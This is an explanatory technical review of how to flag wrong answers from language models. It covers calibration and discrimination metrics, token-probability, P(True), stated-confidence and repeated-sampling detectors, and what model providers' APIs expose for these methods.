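# Flagging wrong answers from language models: self-detection, trained calibrators and fine-tuning

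## What it means to flag a wrong answer, and two ways of doing it

Error detection for language models means attaching a number to each answer a model gives, so that a user can tell which answers to distrust. A language model is a program that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using probabilities it learned from a very large body of text. Its false answers read as fluently as its true ones. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in the autumn. A user who asked only once would have seen a single date, with no sign that it was wrong.

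Asking three times exposes the error in this case, and one group of detection methods relies on asking the same question repeatedly. Other methods use the probabilities the model assigned to its answer, ask the model whether the answer is true, or learn from answers already marked right or wrong. Comparing these methods requires an agreed definition of a wrong answer and an agreed way to tell a good score from a bad one.

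### What counts as a wrong answer

A non-factual output is an answer that is false when checked against a reference answer or the facts. Hallucination, the more familiar term, is broader. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) separates factuality hallucinations, which conflict with known facts about the world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the user's instructions, the material supplied or the model's own earlier text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example of an unfaithful summary, which says that the US drug regulator rejected the first Ebola vaccine when the source article says that the regulator approved it in 2019. A reader can catch this error by comparing the summary with the article. If the article itself were wrong, a faithful summary would repeat the error,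 and only an outside source would reveal it. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same distinction: checking factuality requires an external authority, while checking for hallucination requires only the evidence the model was supposed to use.

The choice between "hallucination" and "non-factual output" matters when an answer is out of date. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a model whose training ended before 2023 may well say that Lionel Messi plays for Paris Saint-Germain instead of Inter Miami. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark, uses "hallucination" only for text that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, so it does not count an answer that became false because the world changed. Such an answer is still a non-factual output, because the user has been told something false.

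Kalai and colleagues class "I don't know" as a valid response, and point out that a model that always gave it would make no errors, though it would also be useless. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they tabulated nonetheless grade answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. An admission of ignorance contains no false answer to detect, so it makes sense to exclude such replies before scoring a detector. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, did this with Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, on 2,000 questions from the trivia collection TriviaQA. They evaluated its confidence only on the 1,784 replies that were usable answers.

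The labels that mark those answers as correct or incorrect can themselves be wrong. The grader in that experiment was a program that compared each answer with a list of accepted strings. When an annotator later reviewed 150 responses, with ChatGPT proposing the labels, 40 that the program had marked wrong turned out to be right. The sample over-represented certain kinds of case, so 40 in 150 is not an estimate of the general error rate. But every figure for a detector's quality depends on labels like these, and a detector trained on them can learn the grader's mistakes.

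### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is a number assigned to an answer that should be higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. For $N$ answers, let $s_i$ be the score of answer $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong.

A score has good calibration when its values agree with frequencies. In the illustration that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) use in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 should include 80 correct ones. Formally, perfect calibration means

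$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid s = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

Kalai and colleagues recall an earlier example of the idea, the statistician A. P. Dawid's weather forecaster. Dawid required that it rain on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other value. This is stricter than requiring only that the forecaster's average prediction match the share of days on which it rained.

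With a finite set of answers, few share exactly the same score, so the usual measure sorts them into groups. Expected calibration error (ECE) splits the range of scores into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each, and weights the gaps by the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

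An ECE of zero is perfect. ECE is commonly computed with ten bins of equal width, which is the default in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026). The paper also warns that computing ECE means treating the score as a probability of being correct, and a score taken from a model's token probabilities may not be one.

Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, whatever the numbers are. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots, for every possible threshold, the share of correct answers scoring above it against the share of wrong answers scoring above it. The area has a simpler reading. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random and bet that the correct one has the higher score: AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half. Writing $s^+$ for the score of the correct answer and $s^-$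 for that of the wrong one,

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(s^+ = s^-).$$

A score with no information has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. AUROC depends only on how the score ranks the answers, so rescaling the score without changing the order doesn't affect it. A score can therefore be well calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, or poorly calibrated but good at telling them apart, as *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes.

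Two more measures turn up throughout this literature. The Brier score is the average squared distance between the score and the truth, lower being better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i - y_i)^2.$$

The score combines both properties. *EpiCaR*, a 2026 paper on training models to reason with better-calibrated confidence, describes how it divides into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence scores, and uncertainty depends only on the overall share of correct answers.

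The other measure, PR-AUC, looks at the matter from the reviewer's side. Suppose a user flags every answer with a score at or below some threshold. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged answers that really are wrong, and recall $R$ is the share of all wrong answers that the flag catches. Raising the threshold step by step traces a curve, and the area under it is

$$\mathrm{PR\text{-}AUC} = \sum_{k}(R_k - R_{k-1})\,P_k, \qquad R_0 = 0,$$

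where $k$ numbers the thresholds from lowest to highest. The best value is 1, but the chance level is the share of wrong answers, which varies from test to test. In the experiments of Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Knowing What LLMs DO NOT Know*, random scores for ChatGPT's answers got a PR-AUC of about 0.11 on ARC, a set of science questions where the model was wrong 10% of the time. On the factual questions of FaVIQ, where it was wrong 43% of the time, random scores got 0.46. A detector with a PR-AUC of 0.40 would be doing well on ARC and worse than chance on FaVIQ. For the same reason, PR-AUC figures for two different models don't compare directly, even on the same questions.

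### Ten answers

These measures can differ for the same detector. For example, a detector might give 0.95 to each of six right answers and 0.90 to each of four wrong ones.

Every right answer outscores every wrong one, so AUROC is 1. The calibration is dreadful. At 0.95 the accuracy is 1, a gap of 0.05, and at 0.90 the accuracy is 0, a gap of 0.90. Grouping the answers by score,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = 0.6 \times 0.05 + 0.4 \times 0.90 = 0.39.$$

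A detector that gives all ten answers a score of 0.6 has an ECE of 0, because six of the ten are right. But it gives right and wrong answers the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

| Score | ECE | Brier | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 if right, 0.90 if wrong | 0.39 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the Brier column, the constant score does better than the one that ranks perfectly. Resolution lowers the perfect ranking's Brier score by 0.24, but miscalibration raises it by 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.90², or about 0.33. Anyone who chose a detector by Brier score alone would here reject the perfect ranking, even though it is the better starting point.

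The score that varies is more useful because it is easy to correct. Grading the ten answers shows that those scored 0.95 were all right and those scored 0.90 were all wrong, so we can replace each score with the accuracy of the answers that received it. This gives the last row of the table. A fair test would use new answers, not the ten used to make the correction. The same correction can't make the constant score separate right answers from wrong ones, because replacing 0.6 with another number still leaves all ten answers with the same score.

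ECE also depends on where the bin edges fall. In the example, ECE is 0.39 when 0.90 and 0.95 fall into different bins. If they fall into the same bin, average confidence is 0.93, accuracy is 0.6, and ECE drops to 0.33, though no score has changed. Small differences in ECE between two papers may therefore come from differences in binning.

Real detectors show a milder form of the same split. Terven and colleagues used 500 graded answers to fit a two-parameter curve to P(True), the probability a model gives to "true" when asked whether a proposed answer is correct. On the TriviaQA test, the Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while AUROC stayed at 0.779.

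### What calibration buys

A user uses scores to decide which answers to send for checking, and that decision depends on the scale of the scores.

Say a review costs $r$, an error that slips through costs $c$, and a review always finds the error. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, letting it through costs $c(1-p)$ on average. Flagging is cheaper when

$$c(1-p) > r, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p < 1 - \frac{r}{c}.$$

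If an unflagged error is five times as bad as having to review an answer, the user should flag every answer with less than a 0.8 chance of being correct.

With this cutoff, the detector with perfect ranking flags none of the ten answers, because it scores them all at 0.90 or above. The user misses all four errors, for a total cost of 20. The detector that always gives 0.6 flags every answer, so the user reviews all ten, for a total cost of 10. It does better only because its score matches the share of answers that are correct, even though it can't tell right answers from wrong ones. Graded answers show that the first detector needs a cutoff between 0.90 and 0.95. The user then reviews only the four wrong answers, for a total cost of 4.

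Kalai and colleagues propose grading models by the same rule. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a mistake would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, so answering is worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds $t$. At $t = 0.8$ the penalty is 4, which matches the review problem, where releasing an answer instead of reviewing it saves 1 if the answer is correct and loses 4 if it is wrong.

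Terven and colleagues measured the effect with an equivalent rule, releasing an answer only when its score exceeded a threshold of 0.65 or 0.85. On average across the two thresholds, the rule released answers to 71.0% of the TriviaQA questions when it used raw P(True), and about 36% of those answers were wrong. The net score was −0.075 per question, worse than releasing nothing. After calibration, the rule released answers to 20.2% of the questions, 23% of those answers were wrong, and the net score rose to +0.024. Calibration did not change the ranking, so the gain came entirely from the change in the P(True) values.

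Not every user needs calibrated scores. Someone with time to check 50 answers a day can check the 50 with the lowest scores. If a user always gives errors the same weight relative to reviews, they can find one good cutoff using graded answers. Calibrated scores are useful when that weight varies. If an error in a medical answer is 20 times as bad as an extra review, rather than 5 times, the user can calculate that the cutoff should move from 0.8 to 0.95 without searching through graded answers again.

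Papers disagree somewhat about whether calibration or discrimination, the ranking of right answers above wrong ones, matters more. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) treats ranking as harder to interpret and less useful in deployment. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) identifies discrimination as the bottleneck, because a model may estimate its average error rate well and still give little indication of which answers are wrong. One published result it reviews is an average AUROC of 0.79, across 30 combinations of model and task, for semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. It estimates that a method would need an AUROC of about 0.95 to screen out errors without losing much usefulness.

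The ten answers support the second view, at least for anyone who can get graded answers. A few hundred graded answers can repair poor calibration, but rescaling a score can't separate right answers from wrong ones that the score had mixed together. The TriviaQA filter ran into this limit. After calibration, at the threshold of 0.85, it released only two answers to 2,000 questions. Both were correct, but the filter withheld too many answers to be much help.

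### Calibration-based methods and self-detection

Zhao and colleagues divide methods for detecting non-factual output into two families. Calibration-based methods adjust a model's confidence until it tracks correctness, either by training an auxiliary calibrator or by fine-tuning the language model (training it further, which changes its weights). Self-detection methods use the answering model itself. They ask it whether its answer is true, read the probabilities of the tokens it wrote, or sample several answers and check whether they agree.

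The case for self-detection is largely practical. Developers replace their models often, and a method that needs no fine-tuning can be used on the next one immediately. Zhao and colleagues argue that calibration tuned to a particular task tends to generalize badly to unfamiliar data. They also concede that models' overconfidence about their own output weakens earlier self-detection methods.

This division works as a first approximation, but some methods are hard to place. Zhao and colleagues call their method self-detection. It compares a model's answers to rephrased versions of a question and measures how unusual the wording is. To combine these signals into one score, they fitted XGBoost, a program that builds decision trees, on graded training answers. That makes it a trained detector by any ordinary description, though a version with equal weights and no fitting performed almost as well.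 P(True) is also hard to classify. Zhao and colleagues treat it as self-detection, whereas the survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) classifies it as a calibration method that works by prompting. When Terven's group fitted two parameters to P(True), it became a trained calibrator, although the signal was unchanged.

Two separate questions do the job better. Does the method use graded answers? And what must it read from the model?

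Graded answers take money or labour to produce, and they tie a detector to the questions they came from. It therefore matters how many a method needs, as well as whether it needs any. A user might need a few to place a cutoff. Terven and colleagues used 500 to calibrate an existing score and 8,000 to train a new scorer. Every method needs some for testing, because AUROC and ECE can't be computed without them. The second question is what the method can access, which ranges from the text of the answer alone to the model's internal numbers and weights. Self-detection in the strict sense is any method that takes its score from the answering model, uses no trained detector and doesn't change the model, regardless of what it can access.

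| Source of the score | Graded answers used to build it | What it reads |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among sampled answers | None | Text |
| Probability of the answer's tokens | None | Token probabilities |
| P(True) | None | Probability of "true" or "yes" |
| Probe, a small classifier | Yes | Hidden states, the model's internal vectors |
| Separate calibrator | Yes | Whatever signals it takes as input |
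| Fine-tuned model | Usually | The weights, or a service that trains them |

The access a method needs to the model doesn't determine how much graded data it needs. A calibrator can work from text alone and still need thousands of graded answers, while a method that uses token probabilities can require privileged access but no grading.

### Questions unlike the ones before

A concern with any use of graded answers is that later questions may differ from the graded ones. A question is out of distribution if it differs in subject, format or source from those used to train or adjust the detector, regardless of what the language model was trained on. A tax question is out of distribution for a calibrator trained only on trivia, even if the language model was trained on a great deal of tax law. The usual recalibration methods assume that no such difference exists. Guo and colleagues, for example,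 state that their training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

Yang and colleagues distinguish three kinds of distribution shift, each with a different effect on a flag. In covariate shift, the inputs change but their relation to the outcome does not. For example, there may be more questions about chemistry, but a score of 0.7 still goes with a 70% chance of being right, so the flag still works. In label shift, the proportion of outcomes changes. The constant score of 0.6 had an ECE of 0 on the ten answers above, but its ECE would be 0.3 on a harder batch with only three right in ten.

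Concept shift is the most awkward of the three, because the meaning of the score changes. Suppose a score of 0.9 corresponds to 85% accuracy on trivia but 50% on tax law. The detector might rank answers well within each subject, yet place doubtful tax answers above sound trivia answers when the two are mixed, so discrimination suffers along with calibration. A method built without graded answers can have the same problem, because its signal may also mean different things in different subjects. And if its user chose the cutoff using graded trivia answers, that cutoff depends on trivia as much as a calibrator trained on them would.

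## What a user can read from the model

A detector can only use what the model's operator lets a user see. Most people reach the strongest models through an API (application programming interface), a service that takes a question over the internet and returns whatever the company running the model chooses. Someone who runs a downloaded model can inspect every number it computes. Several levels of access lie between these extremes, and each allows more methods.

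### Five levels of access

At the lowest level of access, the user gets only generated text, such as the answer "Sydney" to a question about the capital of Australia. The user can ask again, rephrase the question or ask how confident the model is. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) calls this last approach verbalized confidence. The model writes "90%" after its answer, and a program converts the text into a number.

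The second level adds the probabilities of the output tokens. Suppose the service also returns 0.55 for "Sydney" and 0.40 for "Canberra". The user now knows that the model came close to giving a different answer. Services usually report natural logarithms of probabilities, or logprobs, so 0.55 arrives as −0.60. This level also gives P(True) directly. When the model judges a proposed answer, some probability goes to words other than "True" and "False", so Kapoor and colleagues divide by the total for the two:

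$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{"True"})}{p(\text{"True"}) + p(\text{"False"})}.$$

If the model gives "True" a probability of 0.6 and "False" 0.2, with the rest going to other words, the score is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. The calculation is this simple only when the possible replies begin with different tokens. In *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification*, Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal (2026) use labels that begin the same way, such as "card_arrived" and "card_declined", so they have to work through the labels token by token, running the model several times.

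A model also computes probabilities for the tokens it reads. At the third level, the service returns these, so the user can score text the model did not write. The user could put "Canberra" after the question and read its probability, or measure how unusual the question's wording is, which is one of the signals that Zhao and colleagues combine. CalibFormer, a calibrator by Dhar and colleagues, works on prompts that contain labelled examples before the real question. One of its inputs is the probability the model gave to each example's correct label. With 20 examples, a service that returns prompt probabilities can supply these in one pass. A user who gets only output probabilities could instead send 21 separate prompts, each ending where the next label is due.

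At the fourth level, the user can read the model's hidden states, which are its internal vectors, and train a probe on them, but the probe works only with that model. Dhar and colleagues left an earlier calibrator, Thermometer, out of their comparison partly because it depends on one model's hidden states.

At the fifth level, the user can train the weights. Kapoor and colleagues use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights and adds a small set of new ones. This allows training to change the hidden states, which a probe can only read.

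Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the weights for download, has all five levels of access. This let Kapoor and colleagues compare prompting, probes and fine-tuning on the same LLaMA and Mistral models. Access to hosted models doesn't always follow the order of the levels, because a company may fine-tune a model for a customer while keeping its weights and hidden states private.

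Authors often divide these levels into "black-box" and "white-box" access, but they define the terms differently. Kapoor and colleagues count both samples and token probabilities as black-box. They also describe white-box methods as those that train parameters on graded data, which confuses the information a method uses with whether it is trained. Dhar and colleagues call Gemini-2.5-Flash black-box because it exposes nothing beyond token probabilities. SelfCheckGPT, a 2023 method whose paper has "black-box" in its title, needs only repeated text samples.

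Users can estimate a model's uncertainty from its text alone, for example with SelfCheckGPT. *Can LLMs Detect Their Own Hallucinations?* (Kadotani, Nishida and Nishida, 2025) describes that method, but claims too broadly that users can't apply uncertainty-based methods to models such as ChatGPT because they can't reach the internal states. A method described as black-box may still need token probabilities, which some leading hosted models don't return, so anyone choosing one should check.

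### What the providers offered in late 2026

OpenAI restricts access to token probabilities when a model uses reasoning, the working-out it produces before its answer. Developers control the amount of reasoning with a setting called reasoning effort. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as it stood on 25 November 2026, requires them to remove any request for token probabilities unless reasoning effort is "none". GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer "none", which rules out token probabilities for both. OpenAI's *Changelog* also lists token probabilities as unsupported for Astra in its entry for 3 September 2026. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do offer "none", and the guide implies, but doesn't state, that they return token probabilities at that setting. The guide doesn't mention probabilities for the prompt's own tokens.

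Other settings can interfere with access to token probabilities. In January 2026, a developer reported in the OpenAI forum thread *GPT-5.1/5.2* that those two older models returned token probabilities with reasoning off, but returned an empty list when the request also required a fixed data format. This is one user's experience, but it is a good reason to test the exact combination of settings before building on it.

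With reasoning off, the probability also describes only the answer the model gives without reasoning, which may differ from the one it would reach with reasoning. A user could generate an answer with reasoning on, put it into a second request with reasoning off, and read P(True) there, but the score would then come from the model when it may be less capable.

OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organizations that had never used the service, and on 2 July from those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. According to OpenAI's schedule as of 18 November 2026, the remaining customers lose the ability to train on 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models stop working when their base model does, and GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini are due to shut down on 14 January. Steyvers and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1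 mini in an experiment on confidence, so repeating their work will soon require a different model. OpenAI's reference page for GPT-6 Astra listed fine-tuning as unsupported on 24 October 2026, so that model is not an alternative.

The evidence for Google and Anthropic is second-hand. Dhar and colleagues used token probabilities from Gemini-2.5-Flash in an October 2026 paper, so there was some way to get them. However, in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, an undated thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting these probabilities from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash through an interface that follows OpenAI's format. Someone replied that the interface did not yet support them.

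After OpenAI's announcement of May 2026, the software company Tessl wrote that businesses could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon's Bedrock, both cloud services. Anyone who wants to fine-tune a particular Gemini or Claude model, or to read Claude's token probabilities, would need to check the current terms for that model and service.

### What the probability of a sentence measures

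Where token probabilities are available, an obvious confidence score is their product. For an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_N$ to a question $x$, this is the probability that the model would write exactly that answer:

$$P(a \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

But a user wants to know whether the content is right, and the same content can be worded in many ways. Suppose a model always answers the Australian question with Canberra, but writes "Canberra" 50% of the time, "It's Canberra" 30% and "The capital is Canberra" 20%. The content has a probability of 100%, but no single reply has a probability above 50%. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to adding a synonym of one option to a multiple-choice question. A sensible model would split its probability between the two, so each would look less likely than the original option did alone.

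Length lowers the product as well. No factor exceeds 1, so an extra token can't raise the product and nearly always reduces it. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a five-token answer scores 0.59 and a twenty-token answer scores 0.12, even when both make the same claim. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities:

$$\bar{p}(a \mid x) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1})\right).$$

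Both answers then score 0.9. Kapoor and colleagues call this expression perplexity, but perplexity normally has a minus sign in front of the sum, which gives the reciprocal. With the minus sign, a lower value means a more probable answer, so a detector that used one version in place of the other would rank answers backwards.

Taking the mean introduces a different distortion. Suppose a model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.3, both as a one-word answer and at the end of "The capital of Australia is Sydney". If each word is one token and each of the first five has a probability of 0.98, the sentence scores 0.80 while the single word scores 0.30. The five easy words raise the score, even though the probability of "Sydney", the only word that matters, is the same. The mean also doesn't correct for alternative phrasings.

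Kapoor and colleagues measured the effect on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. In its usual multiple-choice form, the answer is a single token, so phrasing and length don't affect its probability. That probability helped separate right answers from wrong ones, and it often did so better in more accurate models. They then removed the choices, had the models answer in their own words, and used a strong language model to grade the answers. The length-normalised score was generally a poor guide to correctness and did not improve with the models' ability. The LLaMA-2, LLaMA-3 and Mistral 7B models they tested are old, so the size of the gap may have changed, but newer models also spread probability over phrasings.

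Even adding up the probabilities of every phrasing of an answer would only show how likely the model is to write that answer. Kapoor and colleagues point out that if training amounts to copying human writing, the ideal model reproduces the whole range of what its writers write. If many of them believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, "Sydney" would get a high probability. P(True) avoids the problems of phrasing and length by putting the judgement into one token, but a popular mistake could skew it too.

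### When the scores are hidden

A user who can't see probabilities can estimate them by asking the same question repeatedly. If an answer with true probability $p$ turns up $k$ times in $n$ independent samples, the estimate and its standard error are

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

If a model gives an answer with a true probability of 0.5, an estimate of that probability from ten samples has a standard error of 0.16. In about one in nine such sets of ten, the answer would appear at most twice or at least eight times, making an evenly divided model appear fairly confident. Halving the error to 0.08 takes 40 samples. OpenAI listed a price of $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra on 24 October 2026. At that price, with 500 output tokens per answer, ten samples cost $0.25 per question and 40 cost $1, excluding input charges.

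Ten samples also give a poor estimate of how likely a rare answer is. An answer with a probability of 0.01 will fail to appear 90% of the time. The exact wording of a long sentence may be rarer still, so it is better to count answers by meaning. In the version that Kapoor and colleagues tested, a second model grouped ten sampled answers by meaning, and the score was the probability of the group closest to the answer being checked. A user who can see only the text can use that group's share of the samples as the score. Grouping counts different phrasings of the same answer together, but comparing every pair takes 45 comparisons for ten samples and 780 for 40.

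The counts also depend on the sampling settings, mainly temperature. A temperature below 1 widens the gaps between the model's probabilities, and one above 1 narrows them. For example, if two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a temperature of 0.5 changes these to 0.69 and 0.31. At 0 the model always gives the likelier answer, so counting would assign it a confidence of 1 whether or not it is correct. According to OpenAI's changelog, users can't set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, so their counts depend on the settings OpenAI applies.

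When a model reasons before answering, repeated sampling can reveal uncertainty that token probabilities would miss. If the model is asked for the capital of Australia and its reasoning settles on Sydney, the word "Sydney" in the final answer may have a probability close to 1, even though another run might have reached Canberra. Finding out how often that happens requires repeating the reasoning as well as the final answer.

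Another substitute is to score the answer with a second, open-weight model. The user gives it the question and the hosted model's answer, then reads the second model's token probabilities or hidden states. One scoring pass takes much less compute than generating 40 fresh answers, but the score reflects the second model's knowledge. That model may flag a true answer on a subject it covers poorly, and pass a false one if both models learned the same mistake. Kapoor and colleagues found that capable models can be trained to predict whether another model's answers are correct without access to its internals, though the training required graded answers.

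A hosted fine-tuning service lets customers train a model without access to its weights. The customer uploads examples, the company trains the model, and the customer queries the result. This is enough to train a model to state its confidence in text, but it doesn't allow a probe, and the customer can change only the parts of training that the service exposes. Kapoor and colleagues added a term to the training objective that kept the model's predictions close to the original's, which they could do because they had the weights. OpenAI is withdrawing its service, so an open-weight model is the safer basis for a detector that will need retraining.

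## Methods that need no training

A user without graded answers can still score an answer by reading its token probabilities, asking the model whether it is right, comparing it with other answers to the same question, or comparing it with answers to rephrased versions of the question. These methods require anywhere from zero to more than thirty extra model calls. Some recent detectors also read hidden states without training a probe on them, which requires full access to the model.

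### Token probability and perplexity

The score that takes the least compute is the product or geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. It needs no extra model calls because the model already computes these probabilities when it generates the answer.

The resulting ranking is only modestly better than chance. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) tested perplexity on answers that two small open models reached by step-by-step reasoning. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, AUROC was 0.63 on the commonsense questions of CommonsenseQA, 0.70 on the school arithmetic of GSM8K and 0.73 on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice mathematics problems. For Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, the corresponding figures were 0.62, 0.72 and 0.72.

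How the user combines the token probabilities matters somewhat. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 methods on small Qwen and Llama models and on DeepSeek-V3. On Qwen3-1.7B's answers to TriviaQA questions, the product of the probabilities had an AUROC of 0.676, perplexity had 0.710, and MARS, which gives more weight to the tokens that carry the meaning, had 0.717. MARS is designed for answers like "The capital of Australia is Sydney", where easily predicted words raise the score of a wrong answer. Each figure is uncertain by about 0.007, so MARS's lead over perplexity could be chance.

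### Asking the model

P(True) takes one extra call, in which the model judges its own proposed answer. A user who can't see the probability of "True" can repeat the true-or-false question and count how often the model replies "True". Each repetition takes one call.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced P(True) in 2022. According to *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026), they showed that models can sometimes evaluate their own answers this way. Liu and colleagues tested P(True) on Llama-3.2-3B and measured AUROCs of 0.48, 0.51 and 0.39 on the three reasoning sets. At 0.39, wrong answers usually score higher than right ones. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the same prompt had AUROCs of 0.68, 0.70 and 0.73, which beat perplexity on two of the three sets. Ou and colleagues also found that P(True) worked better on Qwen, by about 12% on Qwen3 models compared with Llama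 3.2 models, and it was about 10% better on the larger models within each family. Good results for P(True) on one model are therefore weak evidence that it will work on another.

The model may also do better if it reasons before judging. Kadotani and colleagues gave models true sentences and copies in which the same model had changed one fact, and asked whether each contained misinformation. GPT-3.5 Turbo caught 21.9% of the false sentences when it answered immediately and 58.2% when it first examined the sentence piece by piece, while its precision changed little (85.1% and 83.8%). The share GPT-4 Turbo caught rose from 23.3% to 58.4%. With reasoning, GPT-3.5 Turbo caught more than 80% of false statements about geography and companies but fewer than 40% of those about people and entertainment. Reasoning can only help if it brings up the relevant fact, and the model caught more errors about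 subjects with more Wikipedia page views.

These models are old, and they generated the errors on request. To test whether the errors resembled natural ones, Kadotani and colleagues hid the changed phrase and had the model fill the gap. The model produced the same false phrase 3.17% of the time, about four times the 0.775% expected from a random guess. In the other cases, about 97%, it wrote something else, so the recall figures may not apply to natural errors.

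#### Stated percentages

Asking a model for its confidence as a percentage usually takes no extra call. For example, *Inv-Entropy* (2025) adds one line to the question: "And use a percentage to tell me your confidence in your answer." Users can also infer confidence from phrases such as "I think", which *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) treats as a separate type of stated confidence.

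Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that, for models trained to follow instructions, stated confidence can be a better guide to correctness than token probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) summarises early work by Xiong and colleagues, who found that prompting alone does not reliably remove overconfidence, though combining stated confidence with repeated sampling can help. The review also warns that calibration changes with the wording of the prompt.

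Newer tests don't support Tian's result as a general rule. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), stated confidence averaged 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token probability on the same answers. Some models also failed to give their confidence in a form that a program could read. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes instruction-trained models of 3 to 9 billion parameters that report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The uncertainty in the token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better than stated confidence did.

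The largest models do better, but not consistently. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 and found that most ratings fell between 90 and 100. Within that range, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98 and was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) put 200 questions to 15 leading models. Two had lower (better) Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than a baseline that guesses at random with suitably low confidence. Larger models and more reasoning generally improved calibration, but newer models were not always better, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

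On very hard problems, a model's stated chances of success can be far off. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for its chance of resolving each of 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis. Its average estimate was 0.617, and its success rate was 0.103. The ECE was 0.513, almost exactly the difference between the two, as happens when a model is overconfident at nearly every level. Its Brier score was 0.351, while a forecaster who knew the success rate and gave 0.103 every time would have scored 0.092. The ranking was better than the values, since the model tended to give higher chances to the conjectures it resolved. Where the ranking is poor, training a separate model can help. In *Pinocchio* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.65 and a small trained calibrator had 0.88.

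### Comparing repeated answers

SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, rests on the idea that a model tends to repeat what it knows and to vary what it makes up. It works on long answers, one sentence at a time. The user keeps the original answer, samples $N$ more answers to the same prompt, and checks each sentence $r$ against every sample $S^n$. One version does this with a natural language inference (NLI) model, a small model trained to judge whether one text implies or contradicts another. The score is the average probability of contradiction:

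$$\mathrm{score}(r) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} P(\text{contradiction} \mid r, S^n).$$

If four of ten samples contradict a sentence with probability 0.9 and the other six with probability 0.1, the sentence scores 0.42. A higher score means a more doubtful sentence, so the user has to reverse the score to get a measure of confidence.

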